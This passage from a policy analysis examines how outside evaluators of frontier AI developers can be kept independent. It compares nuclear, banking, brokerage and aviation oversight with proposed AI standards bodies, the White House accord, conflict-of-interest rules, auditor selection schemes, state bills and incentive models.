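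The law also deals with the two problems that arose at Anthropic and OpenAI. A nuclear company that wants to keep information out of a public document must give its reasons, and the commission decides. In Anthropic's case, such a body could have weighed the danger of helping rival developers against the public's interest in the evidence. Federal law prohibits nuclear employers from punishing workers for reporting safety concerns to the commission. Such a law would not protect a worker who broke a legitimate security rule, but someone outside the company would examine whether the violation was the real reason for the dismissal.

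Nuclear companies pay for most of the commission's budget through compulsory fees. They cannot choose their inspectors or send them away, so paying gives them little power over an individual report. METR, by contrast, receives no fee from Anthropic but needs the company's permission to stay.

Bank supervisors have even stronger powers to obtain information. Federal examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A senior examiner who leaves the government must usually wait a year before working for a bank she examined. But supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, including each bank's official rating, so the public relies on them to act on what they find. An embedded AI evaluator, by contrast, can publish its verdict but cannot order a developer to do anything.

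Legal access does not guarantee that supervisors will use their powers well. Federal Reserve supervisors identified weaknesses in Silicon Valley Bank's risk management before it failed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

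## Standards and testing bodies run by the industry

Even inspectors with full legal access need a standard. Nuclear inspectors have federal rules, and pollution auditors in Gujarat had numerical limits to check against. Most AI evaluators have no agreed criteria for a pass, and the largest developers have started to write those criteria together.

### Who decides what counts as a pass

In a hypothetical group of ten models, the first answers 1 per cent of the dangerous requests it receives, the second 2 per cent, and so on up to 10 per cent. If the standard allows at most 5 per cent, five models pass. A dishonest auditor who examines one of the other five can add one false pass. If a committee raises the limit to 8 per cent, three more models pass without any auditor lying, and a second auditor who repeats the tests will agree with the first.

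A standard determines what evaluators test. New York City's law on bias audits of automated hiring tools, for example, leaves out age and disability. If a standard covers biological weapons but not fraud, a developer whose model helps fraudsters can truthfully claim to have met it. In the Digital Services Act audits, Meta supplied part of the standard by defining "timely" handling of complaints.

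Companies that write a standard may also gain from making it expensive to meet. An approved evaluation that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a developer earning $20 billion, but 40 per cent from a start-up earning $50 million. The large developer might support the standard because it keeps competitors out, even if it does little for safety.

### Three kinds of standard-setter

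A *trade association* represents companies that choose to join and fund it. It can publish guidance, but members can ignore the guidance or leave.

A *self-regulatory body under state supervision* writes and enforces rules for its own industry, and a public agency supervises its work. AI developers most often cite the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

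A *formal standards committee* drafts technical standards under the published procedures of a recognised standards organisation. Companies usually take part alongside academics, officials and consumer groups. The standards are normally voluntary, but a law can give companies that follow them a legal advantage.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a trade association funded by its member companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The founders and other donors, including the Anthropic investors Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, also contributed to a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research.

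The Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments describes three jobs for outside assessors. For *confirmation*, the assessor checks whether the developer ran its own tests properly and whether the results support its conclusions. For *robustness*, the assessor tests the same safety claims with its own methods. For *supplementation*, the assessor lends the developer expertise or staff, for instance by helping to design a test of biological risks.

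Confirmation and supplementation give the assessor very different amounts of freedom. An assessor doing confirmation works within the developer's framework, though it can still object that a test measures general biology rather than the ability to make a weapon. An assessor doing supplementation is closer to a contractor. In either case, the developer could truthfully say that it had used a third party.

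The Frontier Model Forum's report leaves the choice among them to developers, who also pick "the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". It allows a developer's own staff to do some of the open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they check. The report mentions sustainable funding for assessors as a subject for future work but doesn't say who should pay them.

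Much of the Forum's technical advice would make assessments stricter. The Forum suggests repeating tests whose results fall just short of a danger threshold, and it warns reviewers about developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. It also says it is describing its members' current and emerging practices because no agreed standards exist. But descriptions like this can become the standard if a regulator later looks for guidance on good practice and finds only one detailed source.

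### From a referee to a private authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would be stronger than a trade association. It would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the proposal led to talks among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The talks had already begun when Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*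 (2026).

By late September, the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The plan did not include government oversight. The companies had first wanted a federally supervised body, but a White House order that might have created one stalled, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

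The fullest public description of the plan comes from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Relaying The Information's reporting, 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four likely tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
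- certifying auditors

The founders had not decided whether SAFA would also test models. Some thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that already does some of this testing, lacked the resources for the work ahead.

Certifying auditors could give SAFA more influence than testing would. Developers would still choose their own auditors, but from a list drawn up by SAFA, which three developers founded. An evaluator that had angered all three might worry about its place on the list, even if it took no money from them.

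The staff ties described earlier could reappear here. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list, and it may be that neither becomes an adviser. If Barnes did, she would be advising a body that might certify METR.

SAFA would also write the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. The founders did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to be included in the first round, though more capable models from them could qualify later. That would spare smaller companies the early costs, but they would also have to meet standards written by their largest competitors, which some people in the industry told The Information they feared.

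### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four steps. Each company promises to

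1. monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are "operating as intended"
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

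The third step lets the company set its own pass mark, because the company decides what its safeguards are meant to do. If one developer designs a filter to stop 99 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack and another designs one to stop 60 per cent, both could pass, even though the second would let through 40 times as many requests. In the Forum's terms, the accord requires confirmation but not robustness.

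Because the accord does not define independence, as Desai complained, a developer could keep the promise by hiring a consultancy that sells its products.

The timetable makes this worse, because the companies will choose their auditors before the control standards are due. After meeting with a White House task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), they agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. Their dates for control standards and board reviews fall the following January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

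Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the accord's four steps repeat what the companies already do or had already promised. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute at Harvard, told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm from decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". These costs are negative externalities, and the accord does not make developers bear any of them.

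According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". If Congress copied the third step word for word, the law would require an audit against the company's own intentions, and companies could cite a pass as proof that they had obeyed the law.

Trump said he was considering a board of ten people to police AI safety. Its independence would depend on whom he appointed, and the companies also have influence over that choice. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An accounting firm that had received that much from a client could hardly audit that client, although the donation does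 not show that Brockman shaped the accord. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects more broadly that a few executives and officials are making these decisions in private, and argues that any governing body should be representative, transparent and accountable.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Europe has a more formal process. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is drafting these standards.

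In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, reported that 55 per cent (about 79) of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Consultants are hard to classify because they may be working for a client not named on the list, or for no client at all.

These members have less formal power than the figure suggests, because even a majority of members cannot adopt a standard by themselves. Under the rules of CEN and CENELEC, national standards bodies approve the final text, and larger countries have more votes. The European Commission then decides whether to recognise the standard.

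Drafting standards gives companies influence that the votes do not reflect. National bodies mostly vote on a finished text, and by then the experts who attended dozens of meetings have settled its definitions and thresholds. A large company can pay someone to attend these meetings full time, while a disability charity may have one person who also covers five other subjects. EU law supports the participation of groups that represent consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote on the final text. The national bodies also rely on their own committees, in which companies take part.

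The 55 per cent figure is evidence that companies had an opportunity to capture the committee. To find out whether they used it, a researcher could compare successive drafts with the comments each side made. If consumer groups asked for error rates broken down by disability, and the requirement was dropped after software companies objected without giving a technical reason, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than a headcount. A committee with few company members might write requirements that nobody could test.

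The Commission requested the standards and can refuse to recognise them, so companies are not simply assessing their own work, which is what Whittlestone and Clark feared. But refusing a standard would leave companies without guidance, so the Commission may prefer to accept a weak one.

### FINRA, INPO and Boeing

FINRA gets its money from the firms it regulates, as SAFA presumably would. Three other features keep that money from giving firms control:

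- The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules, can inspect FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties.
- Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.
- A firm that FINRA expels generally cannot do business with the public.

Even so, FINRA has missed large frauds. Its own 2009 review found that staff had failed for years to act on warnings about Allen Stanford, who sold investors billions of dollars in fraudulent certificates of deposit.

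SAFA, as planned, would be funded by industry like FINRA but, unlike FINRA, would have no public supervisor. The reports do not describe how it would punish anyone. A developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models, whereas a brokerage that left FINRA would usually have to close.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies more on peer pressure. American nuclear companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and rate each plant. INPO shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. The companies' shared insurer requires membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

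Nuclear plant owners have a direct financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. An owner of five reactors could owe roughly $800 million for an accident at another company's plant. Joseph Rees, who wrote a well-known history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), described the companies as hostages of each other. Most of them also had local monopolies when INPO began, so one company's trouble did not bring its neighbours many new customers.

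Peer pressure was not always enough, and INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania seems to have had more effect after the government acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and closed it in 1987. INPO then pressed the owner's board for change, and the company's top executives left.

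The Federal Aviation Administration, the public agency that regulates Boeing, has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets authorised Boeing employees check designs on its behalf. Boeing still pays these employees. In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. It relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. American accident investigators found that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. But the test didn't simulate the sensor failure, which would have set off several other alarms at the same time, so the test pilots coped with a simpler emergency than the pilots in the crashes faced.

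The FAA had the legal power to reject the design but did not understand how much control Boeing had given the software. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. The case shows that a supervisor's legal power is of little use if the company controls what the supervisor knows. It does not show that companies can never check their own products, because delegation had worked for decades before this, during which flying became much safer.

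The table compares these arrangements with the position of frontier developers in the United States.

| Condition | FINRA | INPO | Boeing | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public regulator can step in | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it lacked key facts | No federal regulator supervises the accord or SAFA |
| Companies must take part to do business | Yes | In practice, because of insurance | Yes | No |
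| Competitors pay for one company's failure | Very little | Yes | No | Only if it is severe |
| Detailed criteria exist | Yes | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Few |

Developers come closest to meeting INPO's condition that competitors share the cost of a failure, but only for the worst accidents. If a scandal at developer A sends $500 million of business to developer B, and the new rules that follow cost B $200 million, B gains $300 million and has no financial reason to help A avoid the scandal. But if governments responded to a catastrophe by halting all frontier training, B might lose billions, so it would have a strong reason to help A prevent one.

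OpenAI's Hugging Face incident added to the pressure on the whole industry. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But no law made Anthropic or Google share the cost of the incident.

An industry body whose members cooperate out of this kind of fear would probably look hard for catastrophic risks and pay little attention to biased hiring software, which embarrasses one company at a time. The Forum's report and the accord concentrate on severe risks such as biological and chemical weapons, though this focus may simply reflect a belief that these dangers are the most important.

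Musk has proposed that developers test each other's models before release, which resembles INPO's inspections. Because developers don't share liability for accidents, they would have mixed motives when testing a rival's model. Google might exaggerate a fault in an OpenAI model to delay its release, or overlook one in the hope that OpenAI would do the same for Google. A neutral body could reduce both problems by repeating a sample of the tests.

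### What an industry body can do better

Developers know things about their models that outsiders can't easily learn, and an industry body can combine this knowledge. In 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Suppose three companies each notice one user asking for an odd but harmless-looking part of a cyberattack plan. None of them has reason to worry until they compare records and find that the parts fit together. Even an independent evaluator would miss this if it saw only one company's records.

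Companies may also tell each other about failures that they would hide from a regulator or the press. INPO's secrecy helps nuclear plant operators learn from each other's mistakes before repeating them, but it prevents outsiders from using the ratings to compare plants. A private AI body could likewise make models safer while leaving governments as poorly informed as before.

Industry groups can also move quickly. The White House accord was one page long and, at least publicly, took one afternoon, whereas JTC 21 missed its original April 2025 deadline for the European standards, partly because it has to get many countries and interests to agree. But much of the accord's speed came from leaving out hard questions, such as what the controls must achieve and who may judge them.

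Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone "can't change companies' behavior." She wants measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty for companies to fix the problems they reveal. SAFA might supply the standards, but the other two would be hard for a voluntary body to enforce against the companies that founded it.

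Governments could use the industry's knowledge without letting it set the pass mark. Developers' engineers are well placed to work out how to measure the share of dangerous requests that get past a filter, and how accurate the measurement is. But they have no special authority to decide whether a rate of 5 or 8 per cent is acceptable, because that depends mostly on the harm to people outside the industry. The choice of method can also favour a company, as it did in Boeing's simulator tests, so a public agency, or a verifier it licensed, would need enough technical skill to question the methods as well as the numbers.

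## Independence rules and changing who selects and pays the evaluator

Voluntary standards leave each developer free to choose, pay and replace its evaluator. Some reformers would keep the developer as the client and add rules about money, jobs and disclosure. Others would let somebody else, such as a clearinghouse or an insurer, choose or pay the evaluator.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce chairs, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations, in December 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally should have access to its inner workings. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work.

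Under AEF-1, the developer must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR and Transluce have applied the standard in published evaluations, and the biosecurity group SecureBio follows principles that expand on it.

Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 presupposes that the evaluator has enough access to do the work. If a developer turns an evaluator away, there is no evaluation to check against the standard.

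### Bak-Coleman's objections

In December 2026 Bak-Coleman compared AEF-1 with the conflict-of-interest policies of medical and scientific journals and found several gaps.

The AEF-1 checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone with a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an article's submission. Bak-Coleman found that a contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report assessed, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this.

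The standard's general duty to disclose potential conflicts partly addresses the objection, since a pending job offer is a potential conflict. METR disclosed that one of its assessors at Anthropic was in job talks with the company, although it answered no to the narrower employment question. The checklist therefore works for evaluators who want to be open, but one who wants to hide a tie can answer the employment question truthfully and hope that nobody asks about the general duty. Adding questions about the past four years and about job talks would take little effort.

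AEF-1 also bans the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't ban the developer's competitors from doing so. OpenAI could have financial control over an evaluator that examines Anthropic without breaking that clause. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it, so readers would at least know to watch for undue harshness. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Under a similar rule, researchers at Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested, could explain how an OpenAI model works internally, but somebody else would have to write the verdict.

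Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. The standard mentions shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical, a developer's co-founder gives his shares to his sister, who stays at the company. He then starts an organisation that evaluates it. None of the checklist's specific questions covers this situation. A rule that covered siblings and housemates would be easy to follow, but covering every friendship would be much harder in a field this small, because most assessors would have to list many friends and readers could not tell which ones mattered.

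The last objection is correct that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage, but no disclosure rule could. Transluce can tell readers that it is negotiating a second assessment at OpenAI, but it will still want that assessment. Contracts can help protect the current assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict them after a worrying finding. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, though it does not name a funder.

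### Revenue limits when there are only five clients

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, recommends requiring auditors hired by developers to disclose financial relationships, and requiring a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. It also recommends standard contracts, which would stop a developer from choosing the auditor that accepts the least access or the most secrecy, though the developer could still choose the most lenient one.

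The international ethics code for accountants also limits how much of a firm's income may come from one client. If a listed company supplies more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm's audit of that company needs an outside review. After five such years, the firm must normally resign as auditor.

A specialist AI evaluator could hardly meet that limit. Suppose only five developers need its services and each would pay $2 million a year. The table shows how much the evaluator would have to earn from other sources so that no developer provides more than 15 per cent of its revenue.

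| Developers that hire the evaluator | Share of revenue from each, without other income | Other income needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | $3.3 million |
| 3 | 33% | $7.3 million |
| 2 | 50% | $9.3 million |
| 1 | 100% | $11.3 million |

An evaluator with no other income would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay within the limit. The market has only five, so even an evaluator that won them all would exceed the limit with every one, and its rivals would have no clients.

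If a rule limits evaluation fees, an evaluator's other income could come from donors, who may own shares in AI companies, or from businesses that want help with the developers' products. Large consultancies already have such income, but some, like Accenture, have also built a business on a developer's products. A limit on evaluation fees alone could therefore move work from specialists to firms with more income that depends on developers. The limit would be more useful if it counted all such income and applied to the unit doing the work, such as Accenture's Faculty.

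The benefit would still be modest. By the earlier formula, cutting a client's share of revenue from 20 to 15 per cent lowers the chance of exposure needed to make honesty more profitable from 31 to 22 per cent. Few AI evaluations have close to a one-in-five chance of being independently re-checked.

### Assigning evaluators from a pool

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees. A developer could not choose its auditor or replace it after a harsh report, and auditors would not compete for clients, so they could not win business by being lenient. The clearinghouse could revoke an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

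The plan resembles the Gujarat experiment and, like it, would need re-checks to stop auditors from skimping on tests.

The greatest difficulty is the shortage of qualified auditors. Suppose three of the clearinghouse's ten accredited auditors can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If one of the three recently hired the developer's head of safety and the developer owns shares in another, independence rules would leave only one. The developer could then predict the assignment and offer that auditor other work in advance.

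A random draw also gives weak auditors the same chance of selection as skilled ones. If only two of the ten auditors could find a subtle fault, drawing one auditor would select a capable one 20 per cent of the time. Drawing two would raise the chance of getting at least one capable auditor to 38 per cent, but would double the cost. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would also help readers notice a weak evaluator.

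Accreditation can remove the least competent auditors, but only if the accreditor can recognise good work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An exam for AI auditors could therefore reward familiarity with today's tests more than the ability to find new faults.

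Because the proposed fee is opt-in, a developer that expects a bad result could stay out. Governments could discourage that by buying AI only from companies that take part. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audit requirements in public procurement, with the strictest for systems in areas such as health and defence.

### Paying evaluators through a common fund

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, would bring together the founding members and provide the first capital. The plan argues for pooling on the grounds that donations have been too unpredictable and too small to support enough independent assessment.

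Pooled funding weakens a developer's threat to leave. Suppose an evaluator gets 40 per cent of its income from one developer. By the earlier formula, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 83 per cent. If that 40 per cent came instead from a fund to which five developers contributed equally, and one left in retaliation, the fund might cut every grant by a fifth. The evaluator would then lose 8 per cent of its income, and the threshold would fall to about 11 per cent. Under a compulsory levy, the developer could not withdraw its money.

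A fund that the developers manage together could still drop an evaluator that all of them disliked. The developers could also still choose their own evaluators unless the fund picked them. An independent board could fix both problems, provided the developers did not appoint its members.

Such a board could pay for tests that no developer would buy, like the two that the hiring-software developer skipped in the earlier example. A board of developers' representatives might skip them for the same reason, so the board would also need members who represent job applicants and other outsiders.

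An evaluator's independence also depends on the form of payment. When Adan and colleagues judged who controlled an evaluation's resources, they counted philanthropic grants as the evaluator's own for the funded period, but free credits from a technology provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. A fund that gave METR cash to buy tokens would therefore leave it less dependent than one that arranged for developers to donate them.

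### Regulatory markets

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on government monitoring, have proposed "regulatory markets". A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate at which models help with cyberattacks. It licenses private regulators, and each developer must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators develop the detailed tests and rules, and the government checks whether they achieve the outcomes.

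Policy analyst Dean Ball developed a similar idea, "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. In the current American bills, the licensed bodies are called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators and can update their standards faster.

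The arrangement meets the 2021 paper's main condition because the government sets the objectives. But AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers under the current proposals. A developer could switch from a strict verifier to another licensed one, and only the threat of losing their licences would discourage verifiers from competing for clients by being lenient.

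The threat of losing a licence has to be substantial to deter leniency. Suppose a strict verifier passes 60 per cent of models at the first attempt and a lenient one passes 90 per cent. If a failure delays a release by four weeks and each week costs the developer $5 million, the expected cost of delay is $8 million with the strict verifier and $2 million with the lenient one. The lenient verifier could charge $5 million more and still cost the developer less overall. If its licence is worth $40 million in future profits, the verifier gains from charging that extra $5 million for leniency unless the chance of losing the licence is above 12.5 per cent.

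A licensing agency may hesitate to revoke a verifier's license when there are few others. If it has licensed three and the law requires every large developer to undergo regular assessments, losing one could delay the whole industry. American prosecutors faced this problem in 2005, when they settled with the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it. Arthur Andersen had collapsed after its indictment, and losing KPMG would have left only three large accounting firms.

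Companies could also capture the agency. The technical staff it would need might hope to work for a verifier or developer later, and the agency would hear from verifiers and developers far more often than from people harmed by AI. The Federation of American Scientists adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A government could then favour verifiers that share its politics, even if no company had captured the agency.

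*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would put one more organisation between politicians and auditors, but the nonprofit would also need money, staff and protection from capture.

### Laws and bills on outside assessment

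American legislatures have adopted parts of these ideas, which Kalkar and colleagues survey.

| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | A state agency designates IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in 2026 | The state may approve up to five IVOs |
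| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Large frontier developers need yearly audits on catastrophic risk from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | IVOs may apply for a voluntary licence |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department assess large frontier developers every six months |

In the earlier version of SB 813 that AI Frontiers describes, the attorney general would have accredited private standard-setters, and developers that met their standards would have gained protection from some lawsuits. Under the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed, California's Government Operations Agency designates organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations.

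From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from conducting "covered" audits, which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both AB 1405 and SB 813 because they could add to a patchwork of rules. OpenAI supported both and called for mandatory national requirements. Supporting the California laws committed OpenAI to little, since SB 813 lets it avoid IVOs, but a national requirement would bind it.

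In Connecticut, an IVO's certificate will help a company defend itself in court without shielding it completely. This encourages developers to join the voluntary scheme, but it can also weaken their incentive to measure harm to outsiders. In the hiring example, the bias test was worth buying if the developer expected to pay for at least about 12 per cent of the harm to others. If a certificate for something other than bias reduced the developer's expected share from 15 to 5 per cent, it would stop buying the test.

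Illinois and the FRONTIER AI Act avoid the problem of voluntary participation by requiring assessments of the largest developers. Both focus on catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass all of them without anyone checking its models for bias against job applicants.

### Limiting what a verifier's pass means

Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to examine AI in the settings where people use it. A company might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening would need an IVO. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's authors, gives the example of an AI agent that judges whether a customer's challenge to an insurance decision is valid. A general test of the model may reveal little about how well the agent does that job.

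Under their design, a finding would apply only within a stated scope. The verifier would record the version it tested, the permitted uses, the people the system could affect and anything it did not examine. An updated model would need a new review, and a favourable finding about one hospital's system would not apply to another hospital's. HireVue could not easily have used such a finding to make a broad claim about its products, because the record would have listed what the consultancy had not examined.

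A verifier also needs a rule for evidence it never receives. Suppose it must check 20 requirements, and the developer withholds the records for three. If the verifier reports only on the other 17 and all pass, the developer can advertise a perfect score. If a requirement cannot pass without evidence, those three stay open and the developer has a reason to hand over the records. The rule would be especially useful when the developer controls the verifier's access.

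Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers, rather than verifiers, decide which risks deserve regulation. Lawmakers would consider how severe and reversible a harm could be and how vulnerable the affected people are. Verifiers therefore could not narrow their remit to please clients or widen it to win more work. Outsiders would still depend on lawmakers to include the harms that affect them.

The paper also considers how a fund could separate the payer from the evaluator without burdening taxpayers. Even a licensed verifier with a careful boundary and a rule on missing evidence would have a reason to please a developer that could replace it the next year.

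### Why rewards for catching faults can fail

One way to encourage auditors to be strict is to pay them for each unsafe company they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) tests this idea using evolutionary game theory. In its model, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies try different strategies and tend to copy the ones that earn more.

Each auditor first decides whether to invest in careful testing. Companies see that decision and then choose how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only when they face a careful auditor. In the main example, a careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and a careless one never does. Careful work costs the auditor 1 unit more than it earns from clients, while careless work breaks even.

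Bova compares two ways for a government to spend 1.2 units per company. It can pay the money as a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Or it can pay every auditor and take the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour, an arrangement Bova calls "Vigilant Incentives". The table shows the auditor's expected profit.

| Companies' behaviour | Careful auditor, bounty | Careless auditor, bounty | Careful auditor, vigilant payment | Careless auditor, vigilant payment |
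|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, careful auditors always earn less than careless ones. A larger bounty would not solve the problem. If it made careful auditing profitable while companies were unsafe, companies would start behaving safely around careful auditors. Those auditors would then have nobody to catch, so they would stop investing in careful auditing and companies would become unsafe again.

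Vigilant payments reward auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour. When companies respond to the quality of the audit, careful auditors keep the payment and careless ones lose it. If careless auditors never catch unsafe companies, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work, which is 1 unit here. If careless auditors caught unsafe companies half the time, the payment would have to exceed about 1.33 units, because they would sometimes keep it too.

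Vigilant payments make careful auditing much more common, but not universal. When all companies are safe, careless auditors earn more (first row of the table), so auditors can become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. The payments can also slow development whose risks are too low to justify the delay. Bova finds that combining the two kinds of payment works less well than vigilant payments alone.

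The model is about effort, so it leaves out some of the conflicts that matter most for AI. In the model, auditors never hide a fault to keep a client, and companies never shop for a lenient auditor. It also assumes that the government can require companies to work with an auditor and can discover what auditors missed. The benefits shrink when the market has about ten AI companies instead of 50, and the frontier market has even fewer.

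Even so, the model shows a problem with judging auditors by the number of faults they report. An auditor who finds none may be careless, or the developer may have feared the auditor enough to fix everything beforehand. A licensing agency can tell which is true only by checking what happens after the audit, so it needs its own information about AI incidents.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

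AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The developer would choose the insurer and pay the premium, and the insurer would assess the risk itself or hire an evaluator. The developer could switch to another insurer after a harsh assessment, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay the claims.

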